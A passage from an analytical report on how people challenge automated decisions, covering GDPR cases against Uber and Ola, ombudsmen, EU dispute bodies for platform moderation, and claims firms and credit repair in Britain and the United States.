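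Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, such as taking a needless detour. The regulator has not published its own count of the drivers affected, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Under the GDPR, regulators must consider that number when they set a fine. They also consider the company's size, and Rijo calculates that this fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, compared with a maximum of 4%.

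Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. It is also appealing the €290 million fine (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*).

No driver seems to have received compensation through the complaint. The three fines total about €1.1 billion, but regulators' fines go to the state. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Sterling that the group is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver whom Uber's software suspended in 2018 has waited eight years for a regulator to call the practice unlawful, and would still have to join a lawsuit to recover any lost income.

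Current drivers may have gained more. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber as saying that it dropped the policies "years ago". The investigation began in 2021 and the violations ended in 2022, so the complaint may have prompted the change, though Uber might have made it anyway. The complaint came from 171 people, but the regulator examined how Uber treated drivers across Europe.

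### How much human involvement is enough?

The French case was fairly simple in one respect, because the regulator found that no human had taken part. Courts in Amsterdam had a harder case, in which Uber said its employees had made the final decision.

The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported drivers in three cases against Uber and a rival app, Ola. One case concerned four drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged them, and two employees in a specialist team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*.

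The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the employees' part in the dismissals was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports. The employees worked in Kraków, and Uber had not shown what qualifications they had or explained how they influenced the result, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court therefore treated the dismissals of three drivers as solely automated. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

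This ruling could help more people than the fine does, if other courts follow it. Many companies have an employee confirm what the software recommends, as the British employers in the ICO's study of hiring software did. In Amsterdam, Uber had to show what its employees had contributed, and describing its procedures wasn't enough. The interview also lets the driver explain, for example, that a detour avoided a closed road.

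In the other two cases, six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how the apps treated them. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used personal data to set pay and allocate work. It considered the effect of the pricing system as a whole, because the system sets the price of every trip and so determines what a driver can earn. A single fare might be only a euro or two too low, which is hardly a significant effect on its own. Ola had to explain its use of earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

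The companies had to disclose the factors behind these decisions and how much weight each carried overall, according to Metikoš's 2023 case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The court accepted that they had trade secrets to protect, but not that this justified withholding everything. Metikoš calls the rulings only a partial victory, because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The court also rejected PDF files, which make it hard to analyse thousands of trips, as a way of handing over data that drivers are entitled to transfer elsewhere (WageIndicator, *April 2023*).

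Uber had a month to comply with the data access order. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had sent two of the dismissed drivers only more information about the human review, and nothing meaningful about the profiling or the software's logic. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. At €4,000 a day, that is 146 days of delay. The penalties were meant to make Uber explain the dismissals, not to compensate the drivers for lost earnings.

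### What many answers show together

A driver who makes an access request alone can learn what Uber recorded about her, but not whether it treats other drivers differently. *Harnessing the Collective Potential of GDPR Access Rights* (Mahieu and Ausloos, 2020) argues that the right of access is most powerful when people use it together. Unions, journalists and researchers can coordinate the requests, interpret the replies and pursue companies that don't answer.

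Unions and campaign groups start with a standard request, so that everyone asks for the same data over the same period. Each person sends the request or authorises the group to send it. The group then puts the replies into one format, removes names and compares the data.

Suppose a driver used to earn 30 euros for a trip to the airport and now earns 27. She might blame a quiet week. Suppose 200 drivers then pool their records of thousands of similar trips and find that the average payment has fallen from 30 to 27 euros, while the average fare has risen from 40 to 42. The company's share of the fare has therefore risen from 25% to about 36%, which no driver could have established from her own trips.

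*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes a two-year audit of Uber's pay system by Worker Info Exchange and a team of researchers, using data from British drivers' access requests. It covered 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which sets fares and pay trip by trip. After the change, drivers earned less and waited longer for jobs, their pay became less predictable, and Uber kept a larger share of fares.

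Data from access requests is now also part of a lawsuit. In September 2026 a Dutch foundation, WIE International, announced a collective action against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. According to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026), the foundation argues that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work make unlawful, solely automated decisions. It hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, gives the preliminary results.

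| Drivers in the data | Share who earned less per hour | Average loss among them, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 |
| United Kingdom | 66.7% | £5,337 |

These averages leave out the drivers who didn't lose money, a slight majority in the Dutch data. The average losses across all drivers in each group are about €3,600 and £3,560, or less if some of the other drivers earned more than before. The estimates are still large, but the claimant commissioned them and Uber has yet to answer them in court.

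The drivers who contribute data may also not be typical, because those whose pay has fallen have more reason to send a request than those who are doing well. The problem is worse for suspensions. If a company suspends 50 of its 1,000 drivers, the true rate is 5%. If a union collects data from 100 drivers, 20 of whom joined because they were suspended, the rate in its data is 20%. Pooled data is therefore better for showing how one driver's pay changed over time than how often something happens to drivers in general.

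Companies can also make the data less useful. In 2021 the District Court allowed Uber to blur where trips began and ended, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. This protects passengers but makes comparable trips harder to find. The companies had also argued that requesting data for a shared database abused the right of access. The court rejected this argument. Accepting it would have ruled out pooling altogether. Drivers received their own data first and could then decide whether to share it.

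A group can at least help people keep asking for their data. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* describes how researchers helped workers send up to three follow-up requests when companies denied having data or withheld it. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link, the kind of obstacle that European regulators' guidelines treat as an infringement of people's rights. A regulator should be more interested if 50 people report the same problem, since a single broken link might be an accident.

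### Complaining on someone else's behalf

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit organisation act for an affected person if it has public-interest aims and works on data protection. With the person's authorisation, called a mandate, it can complain to a regulator and take the regulator or the company to court. It can also claim compensation for the person where national law allows. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme represented the French drivers when it complained to the CNIL.

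Article 80 doesn't cover access requests, so a union that wants to send them for its members has to rely on ordinary national rules about acting for another person, or have members send their own.

Member states may also let these organisations complain or sue without anyone's mandate. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case against Meta, that a German consumer federation could sue on this basis without identifying anyone whose rights Meta had infringed. This could matter a great deal when few people complain, because a consumer group in a country that allows it could challenge the credit agency that scored Irena even if no applicant, including her, had noticed a problem. Britain considered allowing such complaints and decided against it in 2021.

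Without a mandate, though, Article 80 lets an organisation try to stop a practice but doesn't mention compensation. WIE International therefore has a good reason to keep signing up drivers, although Dutch law has its own procedure for collective claims.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The Uber drivers had to get information from the company after the harm was done. The Platform Work Directive, an EU law adopted in 2024, requires companies that organise work through apps to give much of this information to workers' representatives. They must provide details of their automated systems before introducing them, before making changes that affect working conditions, and whenever the representatives ask. At least every two years, companies must also evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people and involve the representatives in the evaluation.

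The directive covers decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone, so drivers would not have to show that a decision was "solely" automated. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. The people who oversee the software need the training and authority to overrule it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Representatives can ask for a review of a particular decision, and the company must answer in writing within two weeks. The company must also provide a private channel for people to contact one another and their representatives, which would make it much easier to organise drivers who never meet.

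Some of the rights depend on whether the drivers are employees. The company must consult employees' representatives about new systems, and they can bring in an expert. If the company has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's reasonable costs. Representatives of self-employed drivers get only the rights that concern personal data. France's highest court has ruled that Uber drivers are independent contractors, but according to Eurofound's *France highest court rules that Uber drivers are independent contractors*, the directive's presumption of employment could change this.

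Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It won't be clear how many met the deadline until the European Commission has checked the laws they report. Drivers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline they still have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where the ADCU's members work.

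### Delay, money and control

Six years passed between the French drivers' complaint and the fine for deactivating accounts, which is far too slow for someone who needs to pay next month's rent. But acting alone isn't necessarily faster. CK's individual dispute over an Austrian phone contract took more than five years. Such delays are a strong reason to make regulators faster and to suspend fewer people before a review, but they don't count much against complaining as a group.

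Long cases also need money, and campaign groups often depend on grants and donations. A donor may move on to another cause long before a regulator decides. WIE International has turned to a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital. Under WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, drivers pay nothing if the claim fails. If it succeeds, the funder recovers its costs and takes up to 25% of each driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members, unless the foundation can get Uber to pay. A driver who won €7,508 could give up €1,877, plus a share of the costs.

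For most drivers that is a reasonable price for a claim they could never afford to bring alone. The greater problem is that commercial funders may not support small cases. If 126 deactivated drivers each won €10,000, a 25% fee would bring in €315,000, which might not cover the lawyers. The pay claim could involve 100,000 drivers in Britain alone, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's invitation *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). If each of them won €1,000, the fee would be €25 million. Small groups who have suffered serious harm will still need donors, unions or legal aid.

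An organisation may also want something different from the people it represents. A driver who has lost her account may want it back this week, while a union may want a ruling that protects all its members, or recognition that drivers are employees, though some drivers would rather stay self-employed. Under the WIE International agreement, the foundation chooses the strategy and can turn down a settlement it considers too low, even if a particular driver would take it. Drivers can leave at any time, but anyone who leaves after the foundation has filed its case still owes the fee if the case later brings them compensation.

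These terms make sense because a company could otherwise pay off the most determined claimants one by one, much as the Australian government did when it recalculated the debts of people who sued over Robodebt. Dutch judges also have to approve a settlement before it binds the whole group. Still, a driver should know before signing whether the organisation will help with her own account or only with the collective claim. A union can more easily do both, because it can send an officer to argue for her reinstatement while the lawsuit continues. Union members can also vote for new leaders if they dislike the union's priorities.

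## What can ombudsmen and independent dispute bodies do?

Ombudsmen and independent dispute bodies are supposed to be impartial, so their conclusions are harder to dismiss as one party's view than a union's or lawyer's. They may also be able to see records that the affected person can't. Ombudsmen have mostly investigated governments, but since 2024 independent dispute bodies have also reviewed decisions by online platforms in the EU.

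### An ombudsman's powers

Complaining to an ombudsman is free and doesn't require a lawyer, though people usually have to complain to the organisation first. The ombudsman can then demand files and question officials. Many ombudsmen can also investigate without a complaint, which matters when software makes the same mistake in thousands of cases and the people affected don't know. After investigating, the ombudsman publishes findings and recommends a remedy, such as an apology, a refund or a new procedure. The organisation can refuse, although a minister may then have to defend the refusal in parliament.

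These powers vary. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman has long been able to investigate a government department only after a member of parliament passes on a complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about British banks, is unusually strong because its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. If Irena lived in Leeds, she could complain to the service once the bank had rejected her complaint or taken too long to answer. The service generally leaves lending decisions to the lender's commercial judgement, so it probably wouldn't order the bank to give her the loan. It could still find that the bank had treated her unfairly and tell the bank to put that right.

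### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and account for it later. In the 2010s, if parents couldn't document all their costs, the Tax Administration's benefits office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and paid 500 euros too little towards the childcare could have to repay the full 10,000. Tens of thousands of families got into serious trouble this way, and officials wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters.

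The decisions were partly automated. A self-learning risk model selected applications for extra checks, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials then decided whether to stop or reclaim the benefit. But the families whose cases first exposed the scandal came under suspicion in another way, because fraud investigators suspected the childminding agency they used in Eindhoven. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of the agency's customers as a group.

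Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, challenged the decisions on the parents' behalf. Because her clients had all used the same agency, she could see that the office was treating them as a group. But her appeals took years, and each was about one family's money. The case also reached the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen.

The ombudsman's August 2017 report, whose title means "No power play but fair play", examined the treatment of 232 families and found it disproportionately harsh. The office had stopped their payments before establishing that each parent had done something wrong. It had not made clear which documents were missing and had kept parents waiting far too long for answers to their objections. The ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation.

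The report was right, but it didn't end the harm. The office did not have to follow the recommendations, and the families waited until late 2019 for compensation. The report covered only one group, so it did not help parents elsewhere whose benefits the office had reclaimed in full. The office could also reply that the law required it to reclaim everything, because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, had accepted that reading. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, had advised in a 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the Eindhoven parents, but the memo did not become public until 2020.

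Journalists and members of parliament applied the pressure that the ombudsman could not. From 2018, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL pursued the story, while the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding answers from the government. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation and allowed the office to reclaim a proportionate amount. That ruling did the most to stop new injustices because it applied to everyone. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The government promised 30,000 euros to each wronged parent and resigned in January 2021.

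It's hard to say how much of this the ombudsman caused. His report gave journalists and MPs an official finding to build on, which the Australian ombudsman's first report on Robodebt did not. But the Dutch government didn't resign until almost three and a half years after he published it. Even when an ombudsman is right, a court, a minister or a parliament has to act on the findings.

### Investigating without a complaint

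Some ombudsmen now examine automated systems before there is a scandal. In November 2024 the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman for public services and discrimination, published a report on algorithms and AI in French public services. It covers wholly and partly automated decisions, including systems that help allocate places in schools and universities. The report's two main concerns are transparency and human involvement. It warns that an official's involvement can be too slight to be a real check, and recommends clear criteria for what officials must do.

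Such criteria would matter in France, where a wholly automated administrative decision is void if the authority doesn't tell the person that an algorithm made it. An authority that can point to an official's click therefore has a reason to call its decision partly automated, much as the British employers in the ICO's study did. The Défenseur can't impose the criteria, but it can submit its opinion to a court hearing someone's case, which gives a person without expert help an independent account of what went wrong.

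The ombudsman of New South Wales, in Australia, asked public bodies which automated systems they had. In a report published in 2024, state agencies and local councils described 275 systems that they were using or planning. The public could learn about these systems without anyone having to complain. Investigators need a list like this before they can audit a sample of decisions, although it doesn't show which systems are faulty.

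The EU's AI Act should make this kind of work easier, because Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. Ireland's list of these bodies includes several ombudsmen, among them the one for financial services. The omnibus postponed the documentation duties to December 2027, so little of this documentation may be available before then.

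### How a dispute with a platform works

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms seek an external review if a platform removes their post, suspends their account, or refuses to remove something they reported. They don't have to go through the platform's internal appeal first.

A dispute body needs certification from the national regulator that enforces the Digital Services Act where the body is based. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the conditions. The body must be independent of platforms and users, know the relevant rules, and pay its members the same whoever wins. Certification lasts up to five years and is valid across the EU. Users can choose any certified body that covers their platform, language and type of dispute.

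According to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), the EU had eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies by September 2026. All are free for users. The platform pays a fee for each case, even if it wins, unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The fee may not exceed the body's costs.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the largest independent dispute bodies. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and judges whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. It doesn't decide whether content is illegal, although Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, does.

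Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes a case in which the process worked as the law intended. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred the nipples as the rules required. In December 2025, the photographer filled in a form on the centre's website. The centre checked that it could take the dispute, got the photo from Facebook's owner, Meta, and compared it with Meta's rules. It recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

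The centre takes 65 days on average. The law allows 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page by the Czech regulator CTU. The average wait is far shorter than the years that the Dutch parents and the French Uber drivers waited, but it is still a long time for someone whose living depends on a suspended account.

### What happened to 24,000 disputes

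Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information. It made 10,285 decisions. It reviewed the content in 2,907 of these cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upholding it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions. In these cases, the platform had not supplied the content within the time allowed, usually 30 days, so the centre ruled for the user without judging who was right.

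Users won 88% of disputes, counting default decisions, but that figure is a poor measure of how good the platforms' decisions were. The platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% of the disputes the centre decided, if they were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in all of them. The centre doesn't report how many of the original decisions were made by software alone, although software enforces most moderation decisions on very large platforms.

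How often the centre could review the content depended heavily on the type of dispute.

| What the user challenged | Disputes | Reviewed with the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported content that stayed up | Over 3,200 decided | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removal of the user's own content | Nearly 1,800 decided | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspension of the user's account | Over 5,000 eligible | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

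If a post is still online, the centre can view it through the user's link. Once the platform has removed a post or closed an account, often only the platform has the evidence. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Users with suspended accounts, who had the most to lose, were therefore the least likely to get a real review. The 35% overturn rate for suspensions is also unreliable, because platforms may supply content more readily when they are confident they were right.

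A default decision gives the platform little reason to cooperate. A company that fails to respond to an ordinary lawsuit can lose and have to pay, whereas a platform that loses by default pays the fee but can leave the account suspended. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears every week from frustrated users who feel let down by the process.

Three groups that campaign against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, over a third of the total. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of these. The groups know the rules and choose which posts to dispute, so the overturn rate for content that stayed up can't be applied to everything users report.

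### Why platforms don't supply the content

*Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a paper from the dispute bodies' association, the ODS Network, describes the refusals these bodies receive. The most important argument is over "behaviour". Article 21 covers decisions about information that users share. Some platforms say that they suspended an account for the user's behaviour, and that an outside body therefore has nothing to review.

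The network accepts this argument for a user who spread malware or ran many accounts to inflate likes, if no content broke the rules. But platforms also use it when they suspend someone for repeatedly posting prohibited content. Each post brought a strike, and the strikes led to the suspension, so the network reasonably considers the suspension a decision about content. It says that platforms have excluded thousands of cases this way, often with template replies that don't mention the post or the evidence.

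Some platforms also refuse disputes over penalties that have already ended. In one of the network's examples, a user posted about a candidate on 25 November, before an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December. When the user took the case to a dispute body, the platform said there was no longer a dispute. By that reasoning, nobody could get an outside ruling on a short suspension, however much harm it did.

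Other reasons for withholding content are easier to defend. Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms sometimes can't locate a post, and a company shouldn't send private messages or a stranger's data to an outside body without safeguards. YouTube supplied nothing in the centre's first reporting period. A YouTube spokesperson said that the centre had not put the necessary privacy safeguards in place, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. It took more than a year to resolve the privacy problem, but the two have now signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun to send content.

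### Do platforms follow the decisions?

The best figures on this come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and appear in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. User Rights staff wrote the article with staff from Tremau, which sells content moderation software and advice, and both organisations have an interest in a larger role for dispute bodies. The article describes platforms' moderation as AI-driven but gives no figure for how many of the disputed decisions were automated.

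The first of its two measures counts cases in which the platform ended up doing what User Rights thought right, including those in which User Rights agreed with the platform's original decision. This happened in about 90% of TikTok cases and 13% of Meta cases. The second counts only cases in which the complainant got what they wanted, because the platform either gave in early or followed a ruling against it. This happened in 69% of TikTok cases, 53% of LinkedIn cases and under 7% of Meta cases.

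The two measures can be far apart. If a dispute body decides 100 cases, agrees with the platform in eight and rules against it in 92, and the platform then changes its decision in five of those 92, the first measure is 13% (the eight agreements plus the five changes), although only five of the 100 users had a decision changed.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed cases, and in 72.1% of cases with a substantive legal review. As at the Appeals Centre, many of the users' wins were by default. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of decisions were based on missing information.

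The most useful result may be that many cases never needed a ruling. User Rights sends complaints to the platform first, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform changed its decision at that stage. The rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An outside body can evidently help just by getting someone at the platform to look at the decision again. Sandefur suggested that a lawyer's arrival has a similar effect in a busy court.

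Appeals Centre Europe can't give a comparable rate, because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did. In the centre's first reporting period, Meta implemented about half of the decisions against it that it responded to, or around 100 cases, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. TikTok had responded in only 20 cases and implemented half. Those rates exclude decisions the platforms didn't respond to. Of the more than 1,000 decisions for the three campaign groups, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms implemented.

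The German organisation HateAid (2025) tested the system from the user's side by reporting illegal posts on five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and following up the refusals. The test covered 301 reports, 134 internal complaints and 50 cases before four dispute bodies, according to a German version of the study. HateAid found serious deficiencies in how platforms were applying the new rules. It supports victims of online abuse and chose the posts itself, so its results don't represent complaints in general.

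Many users never reach a dispute body. According to the ODS Network, one platform mentions the option only after users click a link labelled "Information for people in the EU", although the Act requires this information to be easily accessible. In November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and internal complaints legally binding (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Easier internal complaints should help more people than the dispute bodies do, but they won't make Meta follow those bodies' decisions.

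### The platforms' side

Platforms complain mainly about money. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from an industry partnership that represents platforms in talks with the dispute bodies, argue that free complaints encourage quantity over quality. They cite a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which found that outside dispute resolution made a platform's decisions more accurate. Unlike the system the EU adopted, however, the experiment made decisions binding and charged complainants a substantial fee, which they got back only if they won.

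The Act allows a small fee, but users can choose a body that doesn't charge one. Hungary's body used to charge about 10 euros and dropped the fee in March 2026. Competition for users could have a worse effect than the loss of a fee. A body that earns money from every case has a reason to attract complainants, and one way to attract them is to rule in their favour. The ban on linking members' pay to the outcome doesn't remove this incentive, because the body itself still needs cases.

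There's no good evidence that it has distorted decisions. The Appeals Centre upheld 41% of the decisions it reviewed, which a body trying to please every user would be unlikely to do. Some critics might suspect the opposite bias, because the centre's start-up money came from a trust Meta set up for its own Oversight Board. Platform fees now fund the centre. A regulator could test for bias by sending the same cases to several bodies and comparing the results.

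In *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), the technology industry association CCIA Europe also warned about uneven expertise, weak data protection and people who submit the same complaint to several bodies. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Google, Meta, TikTok and others repeated the warnings about inconsistency, abuse and rising costs. The ODS Network replies that it sees no worrying pattern of abuse in its data. Roughly half of the complaints to both the Appeals Centre and User Rights were ineligible. These complaints waste time, but users can hardly know the limits of Article 21 when platforms and dispute bodies still disagree about them.

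A refundable fee would deter some of these complaints, but also some good ones. A user who thinks she has an even chance of winning would expect to lose five euros on a 10-euro fee, and might not dispute the deletion of a single comment. Campaign groups with hundreds of disputes would have to pay thousands of euros upfront.

Platforms can also argue that disputes are a tiny and untypical sample of their moderation decisions. TikTok (2025) reports that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content that broke its rules. This is TikTok's own measurement, but a platform could be that accurate and still lose half of its disputes. If 0.8% of that many removals were wrong, there would be about 222,000 mistakes in six months. So even a very accurate system can produce far more valid complaints than the dispute bodies have ever received.

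The platforms are also right that they don't have to obey the bodies' decisions. Legislators made the decisions non-binding because experts feared that private bodies would otherwise replace the courts, where users can still sue. But platforms must engage with the bodies "in good faith", and the ODS Network argues that this requires them to answer each decision and give specific reasons if they reject it. That seems fair, because a duty to engage would mean little if a platform could ignore every decision.

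The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, carried out by outside researchers and published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but needs clearer rules and better cooperation. The study doesn't assess whether any particular platform has broken the law. The Commission can fine the largest platforms for breaching the Act, so it could help enforce the duty to act in good faith without making each decision binding.

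### Ombudsmen and dispute bodies compared

| | Ombudsman | Article 21 dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Free, and many can act without a complaint | Free at present, but someone must bring each dispute |
| Independence | Public funding and a legally protected office | Certification by a regulator, with fees from the platforms |
| Evidence | Usually a legal power to demand files and question staff | Must ask the platform, and can rule for the user if it sends nothing |
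| Binding force | Usually none | None |
| Similar cases | Can investigate a whole system and recommend refunds for everyone | Decides one dispute at a time |

Dispute bodies are better than ombudsmen at handling many small cases quickly. An ombudsman's office that investigated 10,000 deleted posts a year would have little time for anything else. A user who wants one photo back needs an answer within weeks, and someone who knows the platform's rules can often give it without a wider investigation.

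The ombudsman's power to demand files would help dispute bodies most, since a lack of evidence decided 72% of the Appeals Centre's cases. But the Australian ombudsman did not use this power when he investigated Robodebt. A dispute body at least has to reach a decision, and it can publish how often each company refused to provide evidence. Such figures are how the public knows that Meta supplied little evidence about suspended accounts.

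Correcting similar cases is much harder for a dispute body than for an ombudsman. If a dispute body finds that a platform's software wrongly removes medical photos, it can recommend restoring the disputed photo, but not the thousands that nobody disputed. An ombudsman can ask for a list of all the affected cases. Van Zutphen's report covered 232 families, more than any single appeal could have, but still a small fraction of those harmed.

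Campaign groups are trying to make up for this by bringing disputes in bulk. Appeals Centre Europe shared the three groups' cases with EU regulators as evidence of systemic risks, the wider harms that very large platforms must assess and reduce. One way to reduce them, according to the Act, is to follow dispute bodies' decisions. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that non-binding decisions are still important for this reason. But he is the centre's chief executive, so he has an interest in saying so, and most of the posts in those cases are still online. A better test would compare random samples of Slovak posts from before and after the rulings, including posts nobody had reported, to see whether the platforms had become better at finding hate speech.

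## Can paid claims firms and AI tools fill the gap?

Campaign groups can bring disputes in bulk because donors or funders pay for the work. Claims firms do it as a business, looking for people with a grievance, preparing their claims and charging a fee. The kind of fee largely determines whom they help.

### Which claims pay

A firm that charges a success fee takes a share of what its client wins, and nothing if the client loses, while a firm that charges an advance fee collects it before there is a result.

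Success fees work well for flight delay claims. EU law sets fixed compensation, flight records show how late the plane was, and a firm can use one template for thousands of passengers. A firm that takes 25% of a 600-euro payment and wins 80% of its cases earns an average of 120 euros per case, and might spend 20 euros preparing each one.

Irena's case would be unprofitable for a claims firm. She stands to lose 200 euros and has a 40% chance of success, so the same fee would bring in an average of 20 euros, too little to cover even an hour or two of skilled work. Other people win no money that a firm could share, such as a disabled woman in Arkansas who gets her care hours back or a photographer whose picture Facebook restores.

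Advance fees make such cases profitable, but also hopeless ones. If 1,000 people with no chance of winning each pay 100 euros upfront, the firm earns 100,000 euros. If it charged only a success fee, it would earn nothing from these people and would have good reason to turn them away.

That reason weakens as filing gets cheaper. If software can prepare a 600-euro claim for two euros, a firm that charges a 25% success fee can profitably file claims with only a 5% chance of success, since each would bring in 7.50 euros on average. Claims management companies have long submitted claims in bulk from templates, as Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) note in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, a study of surges in demand linked to AI.

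In Britain these companies grew quickly by handling claims over payment protection insurance, which banks had mis-sold alongside loans. Customers could complain to the bank and the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, so those who hired a company but would have won without one lost part of their refund to an unnecessary fee. Parliament capped fees for these claims at 20% in 2018. Since March 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority has capped fees for most other financial claims, starting at 30% for the smallest awards.

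In April 2025 the ombudsman service also began charging professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, reduced to £75 if the customer wins. The charge is meant to discourage weak claims, but it also deters firms from taking strong claims for small amounts. If a bank owes a customer £200, the most a claims company can charge is £60, so it loses £15 after paying the £75, even when it is certain to win.

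### Credit repair in the United States

Credit repair companies offer to remove damaging entries from people's credit files, though Americans can ask the credit agencies to remove incorrect entries for free. Since a deleted entry produces no payout to share, these companies tend to charge for the service itself.

Under a federal rule, a credit repair company that sells by phone can't charge until it can document the promised results at least six months after achieving them. The delay matters because a credit agency can put a deleted debt back on the file if the lender confirms it.

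Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, the two largest credit repair brands, charged customers without waiting the required six months. A court ruled in March 2023 that this was illegal. The companies behind the brands, which had taken in about $388 million in 2022, then filed for bankruptcy and said they had shut about 80% of the business, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The settlement that August included a $2.7 billion judgment, which the companies couldn't pay, so the CFPB sent 4.3 million customers $1.8 billion, about $420 each, from a fund of penalties collected from companies that broke the law. Waiting six months for payment would strain an honest firm too, so the collapse doesn't prove that the service was worthless, but customers had paid without knowing whether it would work.

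Credit repair companies also use the CFPB's complaints portal, which passes each complaint to the company it is about. The portal received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). One person can complain about up to four companies at once, so the number of people who complained is smaller than the number of complaints. About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints were about credit or other consumer reports, most often because of incorrect information, which is Irena's problem. The figures don't show how automated any resulting loan refusals were.

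More complaints brought more corrections. The three national credit agencies reported giving relief, such as correcting an entry, in 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Cases of relief rose by about 60%, while complaints of all kinds more than doubled. The comparison is rough because companies have defined relief differently. Some of the debts deleted from credit reports were also probably real.

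The CFPB blames the surge on several groups, including credit repair companies, social media influencers and people using AI tools, but does not say how many complaints came from each. In 2025, companies returned only 63,200 complaints, about 1% of those they received, because an unauthorised third party was involved. They returned another 469,800 for suspected fraud, but a single credit agency accounted for more than 90% of these, so the number may reflect that agency's procedures more than the complainants' behaviour.

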